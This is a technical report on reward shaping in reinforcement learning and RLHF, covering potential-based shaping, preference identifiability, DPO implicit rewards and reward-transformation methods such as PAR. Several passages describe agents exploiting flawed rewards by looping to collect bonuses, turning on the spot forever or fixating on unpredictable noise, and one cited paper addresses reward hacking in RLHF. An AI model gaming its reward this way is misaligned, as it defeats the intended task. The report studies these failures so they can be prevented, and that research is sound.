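Two learners attempt the bicycle task, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The first receives the bonuses and starts with every Q-value at zero. The second receives no bonuses but starts with each Q-value equal to the potential of its state. Both take a step from the first position to the second. The first learner's Q-value for that step is off by −1 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 2, where the 3 is the bonus. The second learner's is off by −1 + 3 − 0 = 2, where the 3 is its initial Q-value at the second position. Both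 learners therefore raise their Q-values for the step by 2α.

Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners' tables continue to differ by exactly Φ(s) as long as the learners have the same experiences. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Almost all the usual rules for choosing actions do this, including ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise.

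A fixed potential is an initial guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually replaces it. This is why even an absurd potential can't change the optimal policy. An agent that stores its values in a table therefore doesn't need shaping, because its designer can write the guesses into the table. Starting values are much harder to set in a neural network, so potentials remain useful there.

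If the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task before it first finds the goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial growth. A potential that undervalues the right states can therefore greatly delay learning, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Endings

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, which leaves

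γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions don't affect the starting state s₀, but they may affect the final state s_N. The original theorem covers tasks that go on forever or end in a single absorbing state, as the bicycle ride does. If a task has several possible endings, the leftover term can change which one is best. Suppose exit A has a true reward of 10 and a potential of 0, and exit B has a true reward of 5 and a potential of 8. With no discounting and a starting potential of 0, the shaped totals are 10 for A and 13 for B.

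The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, which makes the two exits worth 10 and 5 again. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits this remedy to Grześ. It also matters for language models, where every complete response is a different final state. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short.

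Even adding the same bonus to every step's reward can change the goal. On the bicycle ride, a bonus of 2 changes the reward for each step from -1 to +1, so the agent earns more the longer it rides.

### Offset and scale

Adding a constant to a potential doesn't change its ranking of states, but it can greatly affect how quickly an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko show this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal value function as the potential, which makes the shaped reward zero for the best actions and negative for the rest. The agent found a good route quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but it still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or at −1.

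If Q-values start at 1, each action's value falls when the agent first tries it, so the agent has to try all the alternatives. If they start at −1, even a poor action's value rises, so the agent tends to repeat whichever action it tried first. In general, trying an action for the first time raises its Q-value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value.

Their remedy is to shift the potential so that neutral moves have no effect on the initial Q-values. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1 per step and Q-values that start at zero, the potential of every non-final state must fall by 20. The bonus for a step between non-final states then rises by 20 − 0.95 × 20 = 1, which cancels the penalty.

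But the potential still has to be zero at the end of the episode, so the final step now earns an extra reward of 20, even if the episode ends only because time has run out. In the paper's grid-world experiments with a penalty for each step, some runs with the correct shift converged very quickly. Others kept returning to a square where time had once run out and never found the goal before training ended.

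The offset also mattered for neural networks. In the Mountain Car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With the car's speed as the potential, the agent solved the task reliably with only two of the offsets tested. On Cart Pole, where the potential depended on the angle of the pole, shifts that added a positive amount to each step's reward kept performance close to zero, while zero or negative shifts beat training without shaping. In theory, all these versions have the same optimal policy, but that guarantee does not rule out complete failure in a run of limited length.

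Discounting can also make the shaping reward penalize progress. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to one of 101 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by using potentials that grow exponentially, which makes each improvement larger relative to the current potential.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies of potential-based shaping have used grid-worlds and low-dimensional systems, while robotics has mostly relied on ordinary shaping.

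### Bonuses that depend on history

Many researchers give agents a curiosity bonus, for example a reward for reaching situations the agent predicts badly. Such a bonus shrinks as the agent learns, so it depends on everything the agent has seen, not only on the current step. It can also distract the agent. Forbes and colleagues cite one that became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images, which it could never learn to predict.

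Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change over time without changing the optimal policies, provided the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits it, γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t). Wiewiora's equivalence then no longer holds, because no set of initial Q-values has the same effect as a changing potential.

Forbes and colleagues extend the result to potentials that can depend on anything, including the full training history. The optimal policies don't change if, at every time t, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ doesn't depend on the agent's next action. They use this condition to add curiosity bonuses without changing the optimal policies. Their method gives the bonuses as usual, then cancels them at the last step of the episode. Without discounting, bonuses of 2, 1 and 1 would lead to a final deduction of 4.

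Early in training, the agent hasn't learned to expect the deduction that cancels its bonuses, so the bonuses can still encourage it to explore. In two small test environments, the method prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training. Long episodes look harder because the agent has to learn to connect a bonus with a much later and larger deduction. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 200 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 7.5.

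### Turning advice about actions into a potential

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to put a number on every state. "Go right or down" is natural advice for a grid whose goal is in the bottom right corner. But giving a direct bonus for these moves recreates the bicycle problem, because the agent can repeatedly go left without penalty and then collect the bonus for going right.

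Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to convert such advice into a potential automatically. Call the advised bonus R†. Their agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), using −R† as its reward. Once this function is accurate, it satisfies its own Bellman equation:

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is the average potential-based bonus and the right side is the advice, so the agent receives the advice through the potential. The researchers claimed that the optimal policy doesn't change if Φ starts at zero.

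The experiments looked good. On a 20-by-20 grid, an agent with the direct bonus got worse over time as it discovered the loop, while the agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice. On a cart-pole task with a limit of 10,000 steps, the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With each method at its best discount factor, the average episode lasted 3,122 steps without advice, 6,821 with the direct bonus and 9,181 with the learned potential. (The direct bonus did fairly well because endless loops do little harm when the task is to keep going.)

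However, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the claim about the optimal policy was wrong. A potential that depends on the action lowers the Q-values in a state by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. It should add back the current potential, but Harutyunyan and colleagues had concluded that it should add back the initial one, which was zero. There is also a simpler way to see the error. Once the conversion has succeeded, the average bonus equals the advice, so the agent is training on the true reward plus the advice, which is the combination the method was supposed to avoid.

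Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid where an "expert" rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent using the original method never settled on the shortest route, even with much more random exploration, but it did when the current potential was added back. When the expert gave good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent that received no advice. Rewarding an action makes its learned potential more and more negative, so the amount the agent adds back is lower than the amounts it used in earlier bonuses, which discourages the advised action.

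Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward. The agent learns one value function from the true reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two, and the weight on the advice falls to zero over a set number of episodes. After that, the agent uses only the value function learned from the true reward, so bad advice can't affect the final policy. With good advice, PIES sped up learning on the grid and on cart-pole.

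The length of the schedule is a weak point because users usually won't know in advance whether their advice is good or bad. In the two-by-two test, the researchers chose 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also criticizes fixed schedules because an agent may spend too long on bad advice and too little on good advice.

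### Learning from a human trainer

In the methods above, the advice is a formula, but in TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, it comes from a person who watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback as it acts. The agent uses supervised learning to fit a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the person would approve of action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

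TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as a judgement of the action itself and does not add up future approval, which avoids the problem in the bicycle example. If a trainer gives 3 points for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, an agent that maximises total feedback will ride back and forth to keep collecting points. An agent that compares only the approval for its next action will always choose 3 over 0 and ride straight to the goal.

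On its own, TAMER has no environment reward to preserve. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when a substitute replaces the original reward, invariance is undefined unless an explicit construction links the two. In this report's terms, Ĥ is closer to a reward model than to shaping, although the agent uses its predictions directly instead of maximising their long-run sum.

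When the environment also provides a reward R, the agent can combine it with Ĥ in several ways, some of which can change the optimal policy.

| Use of the human-reward function | How it works | Does it keep the optimal policies of R? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward | The agent trains on R + wĤ | Not in general, though the change disappears if the weight w falls to zero |
| Potential | A state potential derived from Ĥ supplies the bonus | Yes, if the potential is zero at every ending |
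| Bias on actions | The agent learns Q from R and chooses actions by Q + wĤ | Yes, once w has fallen to zero |

According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, work with human trainers typically uses the first approach, sometimes with a declining weight. One of the methods Knox and Stone tested in 2010 used a potential. Behboudian and colleagues note that some variants of TAMER bias the choice of action, as PIES does. The main difference is that TAMER's model predicts immediate approval, while PIES learns the long-term consequences of following the advice.

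### When the goal ought to change

None of these guarantees helps if the original reward is wrong. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step forward, with no penalty for turning, so its best policy was to turn on the spot forever. No potential-based bonus could fix this, because that policy would still be optimal.

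Their method, ITERS, adds a learned penalty that is meant to change the best policy:

1. The agent trains for a fixed number of steps, such as 20,000.
2. A user looks at its ten highest-scoring episodes, marks any unwanted stretch of behaviour and explains what is wrong with it, for example "four turns in a row".
3. A program makes 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping the features in the explanation and randomising the rest.
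4. A network learns from these variations to predict how often the user has marked a given stretch of behaviour.
5. The agent resumes training with a penalty proportional to the network's prediction.

The penalty in ITERS depends on the last few steps, so it is also a history-dependent bonus, with no correction at the end of the episode. Like shaping, ITERS adds a term to an existing reward, but this term is meant to supply a missing part of the true reward. The term is therefore a partial reward model, and users have to judge it by whether the new behaviour is what they want.

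On the grid, the agent needed an average of three marked stretches to match an agent trained on the correct reward. It needed about four on a stock-management task. On a motorway task, where the unwanted behaviour was frequent lane changes, it needed 123, because lane changes can occur in many situations. All the users were simulated and marked behaviour by a fixed rule, such as more than two lane changes in five steps. Real users would probably miss some cases and change their minds about others.

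The strength of the penalty also needed tuning. On the grid, doubling it from its best setting slowed learning, probably because the agent received large penalties for good behaviour too. On the motorway, the two weaker settings didn't reduce lane changes enough within 50 rounds of feedback. The researchers could choose between settings by comparing against the correct reward, which a user of ITERS would not have.

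## Which reward functions the data can and cannot tell apart

Optimal behaviour alone can't show whether a reward contains a potential-based term. With other kinds of data, too, several reward functions fit equally well, and collecting more of the same data doesn't distinguish them. This is called *partial identifiability*.

Whether it matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f of the true reward. For a reward R, f(R) is everything that an unlimited amount of the data would reveal, such as how often labellers would choose each clip over each other clip. The intended use is another function g, such as the set of optimal policies. The data are sufficient for that use if

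f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂. In words, any two rewards that the data can't separate must give the same result in use.

Data that determine a reward only up to a positive multiple are enough to find an optimal policy, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Training a language model with a fixed penalty for drifting from the reference model also requires knowing the reward's scale, because doubling the reward halves the penalty's relative weight.

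### Fragments and whole trajectories

A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions from a starting state onwards. A *fragment* is any finite stretch of one, like the video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people. Let G be the discounted total reward of either. Skalse and colleagues assume the usual noisy labeller, who prefers fragment 1 to fragment 2 with probability σ(G₁ − G₂). (This fixes the noise level at 1, but any other known level works the same way.)

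If labellers compare every possible fragment with every other, the results determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single step with a fragment of zero length, whose total is 0. If labellers prefer the step with probability p, then

R(s, a, s′) = log(p / (1 − p))

so a step that wins 73% of the time has a reward of 1.

But nobody asks labellers to compare a clip with nothing, and Skalse and colleagues note that the result depends on such flexible comparisons. In practice the two clips usually have the same length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally. The data therefore cannot determine that constant, which can matter a lot, as the bonus of 2 per step did in the bicycle task.

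Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less. They determine the reward only up to a potential-based term with the same potential k at every starting state s₀:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s₀) = k

They also do not determine the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach. The bonuses along a trajectory add up to −Φ(s₀), so if every start state has the same potential, all the totals change by the same amount and no comparison is affected. Comparing trajectories from two start states would reveal any difference in their potentials.

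In the bicycle task, the straight ride earns −1, −1, −1 and 100, for a total of 97. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 0 at the goal, change these rewards to 2, 2, 2 and 91, which also add up to 97. A detour lowers the total by 2 points in both versions, so comparing complete rides cannot separate the two rewards. Comparing fragments can separate them, because a step forward and a step back both earn −1 under the first reward but earn 2 and −4 under the second. Labellers would split evenly under the first reward and choose the forward step 99.8% of the time under the second.

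By the shaping theorem, this ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy. It is also hard to avoid when the data consist of whole trajectories. Knowing the exact total reward of every trajectory would rule out only those potential-based terms with a non-zero potential at the start.

### Why noisy labels reveal more

A perfectly consistent labeller's choices reveal only which trajectory is better, while a noisy labeller's choices also reveal by how much. Suppose three outcomes have returns of 0, 1 and 10 in one case and 0, 9 and 10 in another. The consistent labeller ranks them the same way in both cases, but the noisy labeller prefers the middle outcome to the worst one 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% of the time in the second.

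The difference matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose one action guarantees the middle outcome and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst, with an average value of 5. The gamble is better if the middle outcome is worth 1 but worse if it is worth 9. Noiseless comparisons can't distinguish these cases, so they may not be enough to find an optimal policy.

How much comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once ties with taking the first action twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale open. In another example, only one transition has a non-zero reward, and the comparisons reveal only its sign. Asking labellers to choose between gambles would help, because their choices would show how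 they trade off one outcome against another.

Noisy labels carry extra information only because of the assumed noise curve. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers whose attention varies and who lean towards a default choice. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal attention × (difference in reward) + default. A win rate of 73% has log-odds of about 1, which could mean a difference of 1 with full attention, a difference of 2 with half attention, or no difference and a default of 1. Unless attention and defaults are restricted, any reward fits any set of win rates. If the defaults are all zero but attention can vary freely, the data reveal only the order of the rewards, as noiseless comparisons do.

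*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that give each response a mean reward and a spread. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The paper solves this by adding two absolute judgements, which measure how often a response's quality exceeds each of two thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1.

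Researchers can also infer a reward from a person's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual model assumes that people take better actions more often:

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such behaviour reveals only the differences between Q-values in the same state. Shaping the reward with a potential lowers all of a state's Q-values equally, so these differences don't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore concludes that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a potential.

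The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for a fixed environment and labellers who follow the assumed model exactly.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | What the data leave open | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Exact totals of whole trajectories | A potential that is zero at every start; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
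| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | A potential that is equal at every start; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same, plus the overall scale | Yes |
| Noisy demonstrations | Any potential; how a reward is divided among possible next states | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale, and in some environments much more | Not always |

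### One constant per prompt

Labellers of language-model data usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The prompt is the starting state, so these comparisons never involve responses from different starting states, and the potential can differ from prompt to prompt.

Let r(x, y) be the sum of the token rewards for response y to prompt x. A labeller's choice between responses y₁ and y₂ depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so it does not change if we add the same amount f(x) to the total of every response to x, or if we divide a response's total differently among its tokens.

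Both changes are potential-based shaping. To see this, take any two token rewards r and r′ whose totals differ only by f(x). There is only one way to reach a given partial response s, which is to write its tokens in order, so we can define

Φ(s) = (sum of r′ up to s) − (sum of r up to s) − f(x)

This potential equals −f(x) at the prompt and 0 at the end of every response. At each token it changes by r′ − r, so r′ is r plus a potential-based term with γ = 1. For example, a three-token response with a total reward of 3 might earn 0, 0 and 3 under r, and 1, 1 and 1 under r′. Potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0 turn the first set of rewards into the second.

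Designers can therefore move a learned score to earlier tokens without contradicting any label or changing the best policy. The constant f(x) is also harmless in training, because the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean.

The constant does matter when comparing scores between prompts. A response that scores 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. If developers use a single cutoff for all prompts to decide which responses are acceptable, the result depends partly on constants that the labels don't determine.

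Gaps in the data make more reward functions impossible to tell apart. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only where they cover the responses in question. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, the data don't determine the difference in reward between A and C. This ambiguity can change which response the policy learns to prefer.

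### The reward inside a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes advantage of the per-prompt constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for π*, the optimal policy under a drift penalty, and solve it for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when labellers compare two responses to that prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

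L = −log σ(β log(π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)) − β log(π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)))

Developers can train the policy on this loss without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the policy's *implicit reward*.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, so the labels can't tell them apart, but they also have the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which one is used in training. This is the simplest form of Skalse and colleagues' condition. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the implicit form, so DPO can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can.

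In the earlier example with β = 1, response A scored 1.39 more than B, and its share rose from 20% to 50% at the optimum. The implicit rewards are log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92 for A and log(0.5 / 0.8) = −0.47 for B. If the original scores were 1.39 and 0, each implicit reward is 0.47 lower than the original score, and the gap is still 1.39.

This helps to explain why the probability of the *chosen* responses often falls during DPO training. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward over the reference model's responses is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the example, it is 0.2 × 0.92 − 0.8 × 0.47 ≈ −0.19. Developers commonly train the reference model on the chosen responses first, so the average for those responses tends to fall too. The labels determine only the gap in implicit reward between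 chosen and rejected responses, which still grows.

The same paper extends the argument to single tokens:

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the best value achievable from the partial response s, including the drift penalty. The implicit reward of a token is therefore its original reward plus a potential-based term with V* as the potential. At the prompt, V* equals β log Z(x), the constant that cancelled earlier. In economics, one estimator of the reward behind people's choices has the same form, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

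Suppose the first token decides whether a response is right, but the score of 1 or 0 arrives only after the last token. The reference model picks the right first token half the time, and β = 1. V* is then log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62 at the prompt, 1 after the right token and 0 after the wrong one. The implicit reward is +0.38 for the right first token, −0.62 for the wrong one and 0 for every later token, so all of it falls on the token that decides the score.

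To check this on real text, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors, a salary of "250k" and a "management position", into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The implicit reward singled out the erroneous tokens and changed little elsewhere, although the labels covered only whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few illustrated examples. The labels would fit any other division of the same total reward among the tokens just as well, so they can't confirm that this one reflects what the labellers disliked.

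### Is averaging a reward a form of shaping?

Romoff and colleagues remark that their reward estimator can be viewed as a shaping mechanism. This can be tested by comparing how the estimator and shaping affect Q-values. Potential-based shaping lowers every Q-value in a state s by Φ(s). Averaging a reward over the possible next states, so that R(s, a, s′) becomes R(s, a), leaves every Q-value unchanged, because the Bellman equation uses only the average. Averaging could therefore be potential-based shaping only if Φ were zero everywhere, which would mean no shaping.

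So a perfect estimator of this kind preserves the best policy, but it isn't potential-based shaping. The remark holds only in the loose sense that both methods alter the reward to make learning easier.

Averaging the reward over actions as well is riskier. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, but one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. If the policy picks each half the time, the average reward for the state is 0.5, and an agent that trains only on this average can't learn which action is better. The average also changes when the policy changes. Romoff and colleagues consider a state-only estimator adequate for Atari games, where the reward usually arrives several steps late and depends mostly on the current state.

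Even the harmless kind of averaging is guaranteed to be harmless only in the environment where the average was taken. Suppose a robot can cross a frozen pond or walk around it. Crossing earns 10 if the ice holds and −8 if it breaks. If both are equally likely, crossing earns 1 on average, so walking around, which earns 2, is better. On another pond, the ice holds 90% of the time and crossing earns 8.2 on average, but an estimator that recorded only the 1 still gives walking around the higher reward. Adding a potential-based term does not change the better choice on either pond.

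Skalse and colleagues prove that if researchers learn a reward from data that depend only on Q-values, such as demonstrations, then in a new environment the reward's average over next states can take any value for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem for transitions that labellers could have seen, because they distinguish a crossing that succeeds from one that fails.

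### When labellers judge decisions

So far, the labellers have added up the rewards in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers labellers who judge the decisions instead. Suppose the bicycle rides two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in another. Each step has a reward of −1, so both clips total −2 and labellers who add up rewards would split evenly, but most people would probably prefer the first clip.

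The *regret* of a clip is the reward that its decisions lose compared with the best possible ones. Without chance or discounting, it is

regret = V*(first state) − (rewards in the clip + V*(last state))

where V* is the optimal value function. Riding towards the goal has a regret of 0. Riding away has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to return. In general, each action's regret is −A*(s, a), its advantage under the optimal policy with the sign reversed, and the probability of preferring clip 1 is

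σ(ΣA* over clip 1 − ΣA* over clip 2)

For the two bicycle clips, this gives 98%.

The formula is the usual one with A* in place of the reward. If labellers judge by regret, a standard fitting procedure will therefore learn an approximation of A*, which its users will mistake for the reward. They can't detect the mistake from the comparisons alone, because a labeller who judges by regret under the reward r makes exactly the same choices as one who judges by total reward when the reward is A*.

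Using the optimal advantage function A* as the reward is surprisingly harmless, because A* is the original reward shaped with the optimal value function, which is the most helpful potential. An agent could also skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest advantage, which is 0 in every state.

In practice the fitted function has errors, and the constant that equal-length clips leave undetermined matters again. If the best action's fitted advantage is 0.1 instead of 0, an agent can earn 10 points by looping for 100 steps, and it may never finish. If that advantage is slightly negative, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Knox and colleagues suggest including clips that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of zero for every further step, which gives the fit a fixed reference point.

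They tested these ideas in small grid-worlds with artificial labellers who judged by regret:

- In 30 grid-worlds, including clips that ran past the end moved the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to zero. This greatly improved agents that used the fitted function as a reward.
- In 90 smaller grid-worlds, they compared training on the fitted function with simply taking its highest-valued action. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. Whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of them.
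- In 100 grid-worlds, agents learned faster from a function fitted to 100,000 preferences than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact A*.

These experiments assume that people judge by regret and show what follows. As evidence that people do judge this way, Knox and colleagues cite their own 2022 study, in which the regret model fitted human preferences better than the total-reward model. They accept that the regret model doesn't describe everyone. The model also assumes that labellers know the best possible continuation, which seems optimistic for a hard task.

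The two accounts make the same predictions about single responses to the same prompt, because both responses start from the same state and run to the end. They differ in conversations, where developers usually train a model to maximise the score of its next reply and ignore later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, it already includes the later turns. For example, a labeller may prefer a clarifying question, which gives the user nothing immediately, because it leads to a better answer.

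The distinction also matters if the environment changes. The true reward for crossing a pond remains valid if the ice gets thicker, but an advantage still reflects the old ice.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Two reward functions can assign very different scores and still have the same optimal policy, so comparing the raw scores is misleading. A useful distance first removes differences that don't change the optimal policy. For responses to one prompt, this means subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 12, 14 and 16 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the distance between them is zero.

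In tasks with many steps, a distance also has to remove potentials. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions from fixed distributions, the same one for S and S′. If R contains a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the second term in the formula cancels the γΦ(s′), the third cancels the −Φ(s), and the remaining averages cancel each other. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

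EPIC doesn't use the environment's real transition probabilities, so it treats some rewards as different even when they have the same Q-values. On the first pond, rewards of 10 and −8 for the two results of crossing give the same Q-values as a reward of 1 for either result, but the EPIC distance between these two reward functions is generally positive. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general family of distances that takes the transition probabilities into account. One version replaces each reward with the advantage function of a fixed policy, rescales it and measures the remaining difference. Adding potentials or averaging over next states doesn't change that advantage function, so the distance between the two pond rewards is zero. This is correct for the first pond, but on the second, where the ice usually holds, the best route under one reward differs from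 the best route under the other.

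## Reshaping and redistributing a learned score during training

Developers rarely train a language model on a reward model's raw score alone. They squash the score, add penalties or other learned terms to it, or spread it over the tokens of a response. Several papers call this shaping and cite the theorem that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Checking whether the theorem applies is fairly easy with language models.

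### What a potential can do for a language model

A response of T tokens passes through the states s₀ (the prompt), s₁, and so on up to s_T (the finished response). Without discounting, the potential-based bonuses add up to

Σ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of every response, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all responses to a prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean:

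(rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − mean(r − Φ(s₀)) = rᵢ − mean(r)

When an algorithm gives each response a single advantage based on its total reward, potential-based shaping has no effect, not even on the speed of learning. An added term that changes the centred rewards is not potential-based.

A potential matters only when the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. From step t onwards, the shaped rewards add up to r − Φ(sₜ). Since Φ(sₜ) depends only on the text before the step, it acts as a baseline and can reduce the variance of the updates.

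Suppose a maths solution has three steps and ends in a wrong answer, so its reward is 0. Let the potential be the model's chance of success, which is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after the first step and 0.1 after the second. The three steps get credits of −0.5, −0.8 and −0.1, so the second step, where the solution went wrong, gets the largest penalty. With a single baseline of 0.5 for the prompt, every step would get −0.5. PPO's value function already gives each token a baseline, so a potential mainly helps PPO while that function is still inaccurate.

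Without the condition on the ending, we could write any function of the finished response as a difference in potential, by setting Φ to zero until the last token and to the function's value after it. A formula that contains Φ(s′) − Φ(s) can therefore still change the objective.

### Bounding the score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

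r_PAR = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the starting model's response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the new response beats the old one. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998.

Subtracting r_ref, which is constant for each prompt, leaves the gaps between responses unchanged, but the sigmoid changes them. The response with the highest score still gets the highest reward, so without a drift penalty the best response to each prompt is the same. With a penalty, the optimum depends on the gaps. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of 4 points multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e⁴⁰. If the two responses score 2 and 6 points above the reference, PAR shrinks that gap to 0.117 and the multiplier to about 3.2.

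PAR also changes the trade-off between prompts, which matters because all prompts share the model's parameters. Raising a response from 0 to 2 points above its reference adds three times as much reward as raising another from 2 to 6.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples and compared several transformations. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. The last column gives the win rate against the starting model after one pass through the data, judged by another language model and adjusted for response length.

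| Transformation | Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | r | 0.1% |
| Standardised | (r − μ) / s | 0.03% |
| Clipped | r, limited to between μ − s and μ + s | 0% |
| Min–max | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile of reference scores) | 47.6% |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

Standardising and min–max scaling are both linear, yet the run with standardised scores collapsed while the run with min–max scaling did well. Min–max scaling divides by the full range of scores, which is larger than the standard deviation, so it shrinks the reward relative to the fixed drift penalty. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty rather than from the shape of the curve. Clipping has a different weakness because its limits rise with the average score.

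These differences exaggerate how much PAR helps a developer who stops training at the right moment, since Fu and colleagues report that it has little effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no value function. This fits their explanation that very large rewards make PPO's value function hard to train.

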